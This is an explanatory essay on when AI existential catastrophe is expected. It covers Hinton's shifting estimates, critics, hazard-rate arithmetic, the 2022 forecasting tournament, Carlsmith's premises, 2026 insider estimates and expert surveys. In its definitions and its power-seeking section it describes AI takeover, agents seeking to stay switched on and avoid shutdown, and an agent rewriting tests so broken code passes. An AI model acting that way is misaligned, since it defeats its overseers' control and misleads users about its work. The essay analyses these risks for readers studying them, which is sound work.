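# When Catastrophe from Advanced AI Is Expected, and Why Many Estimates Say Decades

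## The thirty-year estimate and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and drastically worsen humanity's prospects. Researchers disagree about how large the risk is and when the harm would come. Many numerical estimates cover a period of decades. The best-known estimate comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. On BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, he put the chance of human extinction from AI within thirty years at 10 to 20%.

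Hinton had earlier put the chance at 10%, and he revised it almost offhandedly. When the former British chancellor Sajid Javid asked him on air whether he had changed his mind, Hinton said not really, and then gave the new range.

Hinton based the estimate mostly on a comparison. People have never had to deal with anything more intelligent than themselves, and he could think of only one good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, which was a baby controlling its mother. That control took a lot of evolution to develop. He said people will be like three-year-olds compared with future AI. He added that most experts expected AI smarter than people within about twenty years, and he worried that companies pursuing profit would not make such systems safe unless governments forced them to. He did not calculate the range from these arguments, and it is partly a compromise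 with his colleagues' views. Earlier in 2024 he had said that his own impression was that the risk was above 50%, but that he quoted a lower number because other experts were more hopeful.

On his numbers, humanity has at least a four-in-five chance of surviving the thirty years, so he did not say that extinction was likely. He named no year and gave no odds for the time after the thirty years. The figure, as usually reported, covers only extinction, so the risk that people survive but permanently lose control of the world would be additional.

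### How his dates moved

When Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Within days he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He later told CBS, as Fortune reported, that AI with humanlike cognitive abilities could arrive in ten years or less.

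The sharpest change came in September 2026, on the BBC programme *Newsnight*. The presenter asked Hinton whether he agreed with a warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, that there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) quotes him as replying that a 10% chance "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", and he added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. The same article paraphrases his estimate as "over 10%", which is more than he said. According to Ifeng's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Business Insider* story, he also said that his timeline had once been 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and was now perhaps ten or even less.

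The "10 to 20" in that sequence is a number of years, unrelated to the 10 to 20% Hinton gave on the radio. Ifeng presents the sequence as the window in which the catastrophe might happen, but in 2023 Hinton gave 30 to 50 years as his estimate for a different event, the arrival of AI smarter than people. Going by his words, he could have been repeating that forecast, on the assumption that the danger begins when such AI exists, or he could have meant the catastrophe itself, which would be considerably more alarming.

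On any reading, the period he was willing to attach to a figure of about 10% shortened, from thirty years in 2024 to ten in 2026. Someone who looked only at the percentage would think his view had hardly changed.

Hinton returned to the longer period when he spoke to the *Guardian* a month after *Newsnight*. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the interview and gives his figure as 10 to 20% in the coming decades. The two statements can both be true if most of the risk falls in the first ten years, but Hinton has not said that he thinks it does. He calls his numbers guesses, so it would be a mistake to treat them as very precise.

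One of Hinton's reported estimates is inconsistent with the others. *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), an *El País* article of 21 October, reports in its headline that he gives a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us". Six weeks earlier, according to Ifeng, he had told *Newsnight* that it would be foolish to say the chance was only 1%. Four weeks after the *El País* article, he told Kennedy (2026) that there was "a significant chance" of extermination, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, a piece for Channel 4 News. The 1% could be a slip or an answer to a narrower question, so it is weak evidence that he changed his mind twice in that time.

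### Is the number unscientific?

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use to train their systems, bluntly rejected the estimate when Ezra Klein raised it in a podcast interview in September 2026. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes his reply that the figure is "not grounded on science" and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". Huang added that such predictions do harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college, and that the people who make them have a horrible track record. He said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong.

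Hinton concedes much of this. Scribner notes that Hinton told CNN in August that estimates like his are a "wild guess", because there is too little evidence to calculate a precise probability. Wood (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that in September he again described the experts as guessing at the odds. His answer to Huang in the *Guardian* interview was that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific. He compared the risk to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which anyone told the odds would stay off.

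Huang and Hinton agree that the number is not derived from data. Huang treats the lack of a scientific basis as a reason to stop quoting it. Hinton thinks a decision can be clear even when the probability is vague, since a sensible person would refuse the bus whether the risk was 5% or 30%. His point seems right as far as it goes. If nobody can estimate the chance, nobody can show that it is negligible, and a critic who says it is has to give an argument for that.

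The bus comparison supports taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how soon a catastrophe might come. A bus journey is short, so it matters little which minute is dangerous. When a risk is spread over thirty years, it matters a great deal whether the danger comes in the third year or the twenty-eighth, because a later danger leaves people much more time to act. A passenger also loses little by waiting for the next bus, whereas Hinton expects large benefits from AI, especially in medicine, and does not want development to stop.

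Huang's charge that Hinton's track record is "all wrong" is too strong, but Hinton has made mistakes in both directions, which is a reason to treat his dates as rough. In a famous mistake, he said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they do within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals still need radiologists. By his own account, he made the opposite mistake about AI smarter than people, which he used to think was further off than he does now. He also told the *Guardian* that a few years ago people dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents learning to talk to each other as science fiction, and that it has since happened.

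Some of the disagreement arises because people are discussing different claims. Scribner describes the estimate that Klein raised as a chance of "societal collapse", which people could survive and recover from, whereas the figure Hinton gave on the radio was for extinction. Huang had also told CBS that predictions of AI destroying humanity in a few years are irresponsible, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). He was objecting to a period shorter than thirty years, or even ten. Others reject the danger on technical grounds. One of them is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and doubts that present systems are leading to such a danger.

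### The terms

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent loss of control over its own future. One example is an engineered virus that kills everyone. Another is a world in which people live comfortably but machines make every important decision, and no vote, strike or revolt could ever change that. A war that killed a hundred million people would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered.

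An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes, in a way people cannot reverse. For example, the systems running the data centres, power grids and weapons of the major countries might stop obeying orders, having spread to so many machines that nobody can switch them off. If engineers regained control within a week, the event would not count as a takeover, even if it did serious harm.

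The two ideas overlap but are not the same. A takeover takes the future out of human hands, so it counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. But AI could also help cause extinction without taking over, if someone used it to design a deadly virus. Hinton has both routes in mind. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an *Atlantic* interview in which he worried about the goals that someone like Vladimir Putin might give an AI, and about what an AI might do with no bad actor behind it. He has not said how his 10 to 20% estimate divides between the two routes.

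A system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a programmer might ask an AI agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. This agent is misaligned, even though nobody gets hurt, because it pursued a passing result when the programmer wanted a working program.

*AGI* (artificial general intelligence) means AI at least as good as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One such system could do the work of both a tax lawyer and a structural engineer, with no more supervision than either of them needs. Definitions vary, and looser ones lead to earlier dates. For example, Fortune's account of Hinton's forecast refers to "humanlike cognitive abilities", which could describe a system well short of AGI as defined here.

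*Superintelligence* is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs have had that kind of lead for years, but only in chess, where the world champion has no realistic chance against them. A superintelligence would also have it in physics, military planning and persuasion.

### Why a misaligned system might seek power

An AI does not have to hate people to do any of this. To pursue a goal, an AI agent has to break it into smaller steps, or subgoals, and some subgoals help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on, getting more computers and money, and keeping others from interfering. In the *Atlantic* interview, Hinton gives the example of an AI with the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one, he said, would understand that people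 wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But understanding what people meant is different from caring about it, and Hinton thinks the main concern of current systems is to achieve whatever goal they have. Fortune reports that he expects a superintelligence to want to survive and to gain more control. Even a benevolent one, he told the *Atlantic*, would often take control away from people, because that is how to get things done. The argument gives a reason to expect such behaviour from capable systems with the wrong goals, but it doesn't establish how many systems will have the wrong goals or when any of them will be capable enough for it to matter.

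### Three dates

People who ask when AI will become an existential danger may mean any of three dates, and Hinton has given answers for all three.

The *arrival date* is when AI capable of causing the catastrophe first exists. Hinton's "ten years or less" for AGI is an estimate of this date. In the conversation with Kennedy in November 2026, he also says that AI able to develop its own successor without human help is close. Kennedy adds that superintelligence does not exist yet.

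The *harm date* is when the catastrophe takes place. The thirty-year estimate and the answer on *Newsnight* are both about this date. The catastrophe may never happen, but if it does, it cannot come before the arrival date and could come long after it. Capable systems might be well aligned for many years, people might keep them under control, or a misaligned system might wait before acting.

The *deadline for prevention* is the last moment at which people could still act to avert the harm. Hinton's shortest estimates all refer to this deadline. Ma reports that after briefing US senators in September 2026, Hinton said Congress may have only one year left to impose safety measures. In a podcast the next month, he gave perhaps one or two years to prepare regulation and safety testing, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), and he told the *Guardian* that people have "a couple of years" to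 adapt. In November he still thought people could do a lot.

The deadline for preventing the harm can fall well before the harm itself, and even before the capable AI exists. In an invented example, capable AI arrives in 2033, a misaligned system gains decisive power in 2036, and the deaths come in 2045. Since a takeover is by definition irreversible, nothing people do after 2036 helps. If the only effective safeguard is a testing regime that must be in force when the AI arrives, and governments need five years to build one, they have to begin in 2028, seventeen years before anyone dies. So when the safety researcher Paul Christiano warns of "irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*), he is not saying that anyone will die that soon.

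Much of the apparent contradiction disappears when readers separate the deadline for action from the date of harm. Hinton can hold both that humanity has a year or two to act and that the catastrophe, if it comes, may be ten or more years away. Headline writers who report that he gives humanity two years mistake the deadline for the date of harm. The opposite mistake, probably more common, is to conclude from "within thirty years" that there are thirty years to prepare.

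## How an estimate spreads its probability over the years

Hinton's 10 to 20% is a total for thirty years, and a total does not show which of the thirty years are the dangerous ones. For that it helps to think about the annual risk, which is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. (Statisticians call this the hazard rate.) In the simplest case the annual risk, h, stays the same throughout a period of T years. The chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period is then

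P = 1 − exp(−hT)

where exp(−hT) is the chance of getting through all T years without it. Anyone who knows the total and wants the annual risk can turn the formula round, to h = −ln(1 − P)/T. For a total of 10%, −ln(0.9) is about 0.105, and dividing that by thirty gives an annual risk of about 0.35%. A total of 20% gives about 0.74%. This is slightly more than double, because the catastrophe can happen only once, and at the higher rate it is more likely to have happened already by the time the later years come round.

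If the danger were constant, Hinton's range would mean a chance of between 1 in 285 and 1 in 135 every year, including the first. But the same totals fit many other patterns. If the annual risk varies, the sum of the annual risks replaces hT in the formula, and that sum doesn't depend on the order of the years. A total of 10% could also come from no risk for twenty years and then 1.05% a year for ten, or from 2.1% a year for five years and none after that.

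### Why the annual risk changes

A constant rate is a sensible assumption for asteroids, which hit the Earth about as often in one century as in the next. Forecasters don't treat AI this way, because the danger depends on what the systems can do, and that changes quickly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has given one of the higher public estimates, but according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* he calls the risk from existing models low. He worries about future systems that might improve themselves. On a view like his, the annual risk starts close to zero and climbs as more capable systems arrive.

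The annual risk in an estimate may fall in later years if people learn to keep the systems under control. It could also fall without any such progress, because years without a catastrophe are evidence that the systems were safe all along. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is permanently safe and an even chance that it carries an annual risk of 10%. The average annual risk is then 5% at the start. After ten years without a catastrophe, the chance that AI is the dangerous kind has dropped to about 26%, and the average annual risk to about 2.6%.

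### The tournament of 2022

Some of the most detailed figures on how forecasters spread the risk over the years come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. They worked in teams through four stages, debating and revising their forecasts, and the organisers gave prizes for well-argued written reasons.

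Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring for the years after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and earned a better score the closer that prediction was to their actual forecasts.

One question was whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Rose Hadshar summarises the answers in a post she wrote with the institute. The median forecast among 30 AI experts was 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. Among 88 superforecasters, the medians for the same years were 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%.

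Totals like these have to grow with every later date, so the annual risks are more revealing. The experts gave a 99.65% chance of getting past 2030 without such a catastrophe and a 95% chance of getting past 2050. The natural logarithm of the ratio between those two chances is 0.048, and spreading it over twenty years gives 0.24% a year. The same calculation for the other intervals gives these figures:

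| Interval | Experts' annual risk | Superforecasters' annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | under 0.05% | about 0.001% |
| 2030 to 2050 | about 0.24% | about 0.036% |
| 2050 to 2100 | about 0.15% | about 0.028% |

The experts place most of the risk decades away rather than in the next few years. Their annual risk is about five times higher after 2030 than before it, and more than half of their 12% risk by 2100 falls after 2050. A constant annual rate reaching the same total would have put about 1.3% before 2030, nearly four times what they gave. The two groups disagree widely about the size of the risk, but both estimate that the annual risk rises sharply after 2030 and eases somewhat after 2050.

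The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at 0.0004% by 2030, 0.0014% by 2050 and 0.0043% by 2100, which works out to roughly the same annual risk, about 0.00005%, in every interval. By contrast, they gave 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38% for extinction caused by AI, so the annual risk rises more than a hundredfold after 2030 and then nearly fivefold after 2050. Over nine-tenths of the AI extinction risk they saw this century falls after 2050, so they placed the danger of extinction much later than Hinton's thirty years.

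These annual risks describe each group only roughly and need not match what any one person believed, because the participant with the median forecast for 2050 may not be the one with the median forecast for 2100. The event is milder than an existential catastrophe. The extinction question covered any fall in the population below 5,000 but left out a permanent loss of control.

In both groups, participants with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth, the median risk of a catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, a quarter of the figure for all the experts. That is a reason to trust the lower numbers if people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to predict events well. But the superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters well, and Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small social group who have spent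 a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

The forecasts are also old, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions with answers by mid-2025 and finds the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given a 21.4% probability to the result that language models later achieved on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the superforecasters had given it 9.3%. For the result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, the probabilities were 25% and 7.2%.

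A forecaster who learns that AI is progressing faster than expected has reason to shift the whole risk curve earlier. There is less reason to raise the curve, because faster progress on exams does not by itself make a catastrophe more likely once capable AI exists. So the tournament's 2030 figures are probably the most out of date, and the jump in risk that participants placed after 2030 might now belong a few years earlier.

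### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that also make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain by holding power over people. He divided the argument into premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

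| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
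| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The date affects the estimate mainly through the premise that building the systems is possible by 2070. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with its own and puts this one under "Timelines". Carlsmith gives it a probability of 65%. The other five premises multiply to about 7.9%, so the total is about 5%. A reader who accepts the other five but gives this premise 30% gets a total of 2.4%, while one who gives it 95% gets 7.5%. The second total is about three times the first, even though both readers agree about how dangerous the technology is.

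The separation isn't complete. The loss of power also has to happen by 2070, so systems that first become affordable in 2068 would leave little time for the remaining steps. In explaining his 40%, Carlsmith also remarks that fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and a reader who expects the systems much sooner has to allow for less progress. An earlier arrival could therefore raise the total by more than the simple multiplication gives.

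Carlsmith chose 2070 to keep in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, would live to see whether the argument was right, not because he expected the catastrophe around then. He says the main arguments don't depend on the AI systems arriving in any particular period. His probability estimate would be higher if the cutoff were later.

In May 2022, about a year after publishing the estimate, he added a note that he had raised it to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises. If the other five are unchanged, the product rises only to about 8% even if the systems are certain to be affordable by 2070, so an earlier expected arrival probably doesn't explain the whole increase. He probably also became more worried about another premise, or about routes to disaster that the six premises leave out.

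He warns readers against relying on any of these numbers. With low and high guesses for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worries that long chains of premises distort judgement. People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so each additional step tends to lower the answer, whether or not the argument has become weaker. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, since he already had the first answer in mind and was trying to be consistent.

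### Arrival, lag and conditional risk

Carlsmith's calculation gives a total probability for one date. A simple model can produce a whole curve by combining the chance that AGI has arrived by each year, the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and the lag between the two. In this example, which uses invented numbers, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2045. Once it arrives, it has a 15% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which would come exactly five years later.

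For the catastrophe to have happened by 2035, AGI must have arrived by 2030, so the chance is 15% of 10%, or 1.5%. By 2040 it is 15% of 50%, or 7.5%, and by 2050 it is 15% of 80%, or 12%. With a lag of one year, the same probabilities apply four years earlier.

| AGI arrives by | Chance of arrival | Total risk | Reached with a five-year lag | Reached with a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 1.5% | by 2035 | by 2031 |
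| 2035 | 50% | 7.5% | by 2040 | by 2036 |
| 2045 | 80% | 12% | by 2050 | by 2046 |

The four-year difference between the lags barely changes the risk by 2100, but it greatly changes the risk over the next decade. If the chance that AGI has arrived climbs evenly between 2030 and 2035, the risk by the end of 2035 is 1.5% with the five-year lag and about 6.3% with the one-year lag. Two forecasters who agree on when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it is can therefore give near-term risk estimates that differ fourfold.

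The annual risk in this model also varies over time. With the five-year lag, it is about 1.3% between 2035 and 2040, then drops to about 0.5% in the 2040s, because by then AGI has either arrived or turned out to be harder than people thought. The experts' figures from the tournament had the same shape, with a low start, a peak and a slow decline, but they were lower and spread over a much longer time.

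Doubling the conditional risk to 30% doubles every total but does not change the timing. Moving the arrival of AGI five years earlier has the same effect on the timing as shortening the lag by five years, so published estimates are hard to interpret. A forecaster who puts most of the risk after 2050 may think that AGI is far off, or may expect it soon but think that the loss of control would take decades. These views call for different preparations, but readers cannot tell them apart from the total alone.

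The tournament's follow-up survey asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, with AGI meaning that cheap AI systems can fully replace human labour or transform the world about as deeply. Hadshar reports that, on this assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts' was 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200. The experts therefore placed nearly all the risk in the first few decades after AGI, whereas the superforecasters placed two-thirds of it between 2100 and 2200. Part of that later risk may have nothing to do with AI, since the question did not name a cause of extinction. Still, the superforecasters seem to have expected the danger to be smaller and to develop much more slowly.

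The model crudely gives AGI the same 15% risk whether it arrives in 2029 or 2044. An early arrival would probably be more dangerous, because people would have had less time to prepare. If the risk is 20% for an arrival by 2035 and 10% for a later one, the total probability of catastrophe by 2050 hardly changes, at 13%, but the probability by 2040 rises from 7.5% to 10%.

### The shorter periods of 2026

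By 2026 several people who work on AI safety were giving estimates for periods much shorter than thirty years. A survey that February, before a summit on existential risk, covered a longer period. The 59 leaders and thinkers in the field who answered gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. The median respondent gave AGI an even chance of existing by 2033. Any respondent who also expected catastrophe soon after AGI would put much of their risk estimate in the next two decades, but the survey did not include a question about the risk by earlier dates.

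Hubinger did give a short period. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his September response to the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon, in which he put the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade". In October Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that he called this an intuitive judgement and that five weeks earlier he had given roughly the same odds for an AI takeover, without specifying a period. A takeover can leave people alive, so it should be at least as likely as AI killing everybody in the same period. Turner may have meant the takeover figure to cover more than ten years, or he may not have been separating the two events, but his estimate is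 too rough to draw conclusions from the comparison.

Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, gave estimates for the shortest periods. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said the numbers expressed his subjective beliefs and had no precise model behind them, but they imply that he expected the yearly risk to rise. A constant 4% a year would give a three-year total of about 11.5%. Reaching 15% requires about 6% in each of the second and third years.

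In November he gave a higher estimate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying "we are looking more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" for a takeover over the next year. The quote is less precise than the headline, since 6% is also closer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year unless the industry slows. Judging by these figures, he seems to think superintelligence would lead to a takeover perhaps three times in ten, and almost at once. His lag would then be shorter than either lag in the invented model, and his conditional risk about twice as high as the model's.

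Converting all these estimates to a constant annual risk puts them on one scale, although none of the people behind them thinks the risk is constant:

| Whose estimate | Event | Period | Total | Equivalent annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2024 | Extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | 0.35–0.74% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | To 2100 | 25% | 0.4% |
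| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | over 10% | over 1% |
| Turner, October 2026 | AI kills humanity | 10 years | one in three | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | 15% | 5.4% |

The safety leaders' 25% is the second-highest total in the table, but it implies one of the lowest annual risks. A reader who compared only the totals would put these people in mostly the wrong order by annual risk.

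The events being estimated differ as much as the periods do. Christiano's estimate includes worlds in which people survive under machines they cannot remove, but Hubinger's does not. The question in the February survey did not mention AI, so an engineered plague or a nuclear war that ended civilisation would also count. The respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another did not count a world as disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's were left alive.

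These estimates also tend to come from people who are already concerned about AI. People who think AI is a minor risk seldom make a career of reducing it, and they are unlikely to attend a summit on existential risk. The organisers of the February survey acknowledged this bias in their sample, which also left out anyone who did not agree to share their answers publicly. Carlsmith similarly said that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being concerned about it, and that he expects this to affect his thinking in ways he can't fully correct. News coverage adds to the bias, because a researcher who puts the ten-year risk at one in a thousand is less newsworthy.

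Some critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would suit them. Axios reports that accusation, but its reporters had talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly alarmed. Employees also see models before the public does. People who already worry about AI are more likely to work on its dangers. That doesn't show they are wrong, just as an unusual interest in eruptions doesn't make volcano researchers wrong, but it does mean that ten alarming estimates from people who know each other and read the same essays are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Surveys of AI researchers in general reduce this problem, though they ask about longer periods.

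### What the sceptics expect over a thousand years

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute investigated why careful people disagree so much about the risk. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, read the same background material and debated each other. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group's estimate had changed much. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

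The two groups' estimates nearly converged when the forecast period was extended to a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the thought-provoking result that some people who count as sceptics about AI risk this century see a real chance of catastrophe later.

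The near-agreement arose partly because the question both lengthened the period and widened the range of bad outcomes. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly, about 2.7% would fall before 2100, over twenty times the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe by then. So either much of what they feared was harm that humanity could recover from, or they expected the danger to grow over the centuries.

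The sceptics gave a low probability of catastrophe this century even though they thought powerful AI would probably arrive by then. They put the chance of AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. The groups differed much more on when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do catastrophic damage, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The sceptics also tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of other species, many of which died out when humans arrived.

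The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The sceptics said that such demonstrations would move them more than theoretical arguments. But the institute calculated that the answer to one of the best questions would be likely to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

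## When AI capable of causing the catastrophe is expected

People who place the danger decades away mostly do so because they expect AI capable of causing a catastrophe to arrive late. Some sceptics in the 2023 debates instead expected powerful AI this century, followed by a long, slow change. For most forecasters, though, the estimated risk depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters put the chance of a global AI-related catastrophe roughly five times higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. Part of that difference arises because AI that comes early leaves more years in the forecast period for something to go wrong.

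A forecaster can estimate when AI capable of causing a catastrophe will arrive by asking people who know the field, or by working out when some growing quantity will reach a level that matters. The two methods have given dates that differ by most of a century.

### Polls of experts

Researchers have been polling each other about the future of machine intelligence for more than fifty years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes some of the early polls. In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists answered a poll on machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. In 2006, at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of the 123 people who voted said machines would never simulate every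 aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years.

Müller and Bostrom ran their own poll in 2012 and 2013, asking when AI would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers from the 170 people who replied, out of 549 invited, were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Respondents were then asked to assume that such AI existed and estimate how soon AI that greatly surpasses every human in most professions would follow. The median estimates were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. Combining these answers gives human-level AI around 2040 and superintelligence probably by 2070, so even people who took the danger seriously had reason to think it was decades away.

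The headline date of 2040 comes largely from one of the four groups they polled:

| Group | Even chance of human-level AI by | Superintelligence within 2 years of it | Within 30 years | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| Attended conferences on AGI | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
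| Among the 100 most-cited AI authors | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |

Of the 170 respondents, 72 had chosen to attend conferences about building AGI. The most-cited authors were less worried and expected everything to take longer. Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their medians. When asked for the year of a 90% chance, 16.5% of respondents answered "never", so the true median for that level is later than 2075. Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever they are made, and their own respondents put the 50% chance about 27 years ahead.

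The best-known dates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers of the 2023 round wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 answered. Their combined forecast was that AI would have a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027, and an even chance by 2047. The 2022 round had put the even chance at 2060. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, within a hundred years. The mean was 14.4%, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

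The thirteen-year shift came in a single year, and ChatGPT was released between the two rounds. It is probably weaker evidence than it seems that AI is arriving faster than researchers thought, because expert opinion had recently moved about as far in the other direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey that included some people who had answered the same question in 2016. Their combined date for an even chance had moved from 2062 to 2076.

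### How the wording changes the date

Some respondents to the 2023 survey forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, which AI Impacts defines as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when "full automation of labor" would arrive, the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

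These answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, explains the gap by saying that full automation also requires firms to put the machines to work. Respondents may well have read the question that way, but it was about machines that *could* be built. Perhaps the word "task" makes people think of something like summarising a document, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon. Either way, 2047 is an incomplete summary of the researchers' view, because another random sample of the same researchers gave a date 69 years later.

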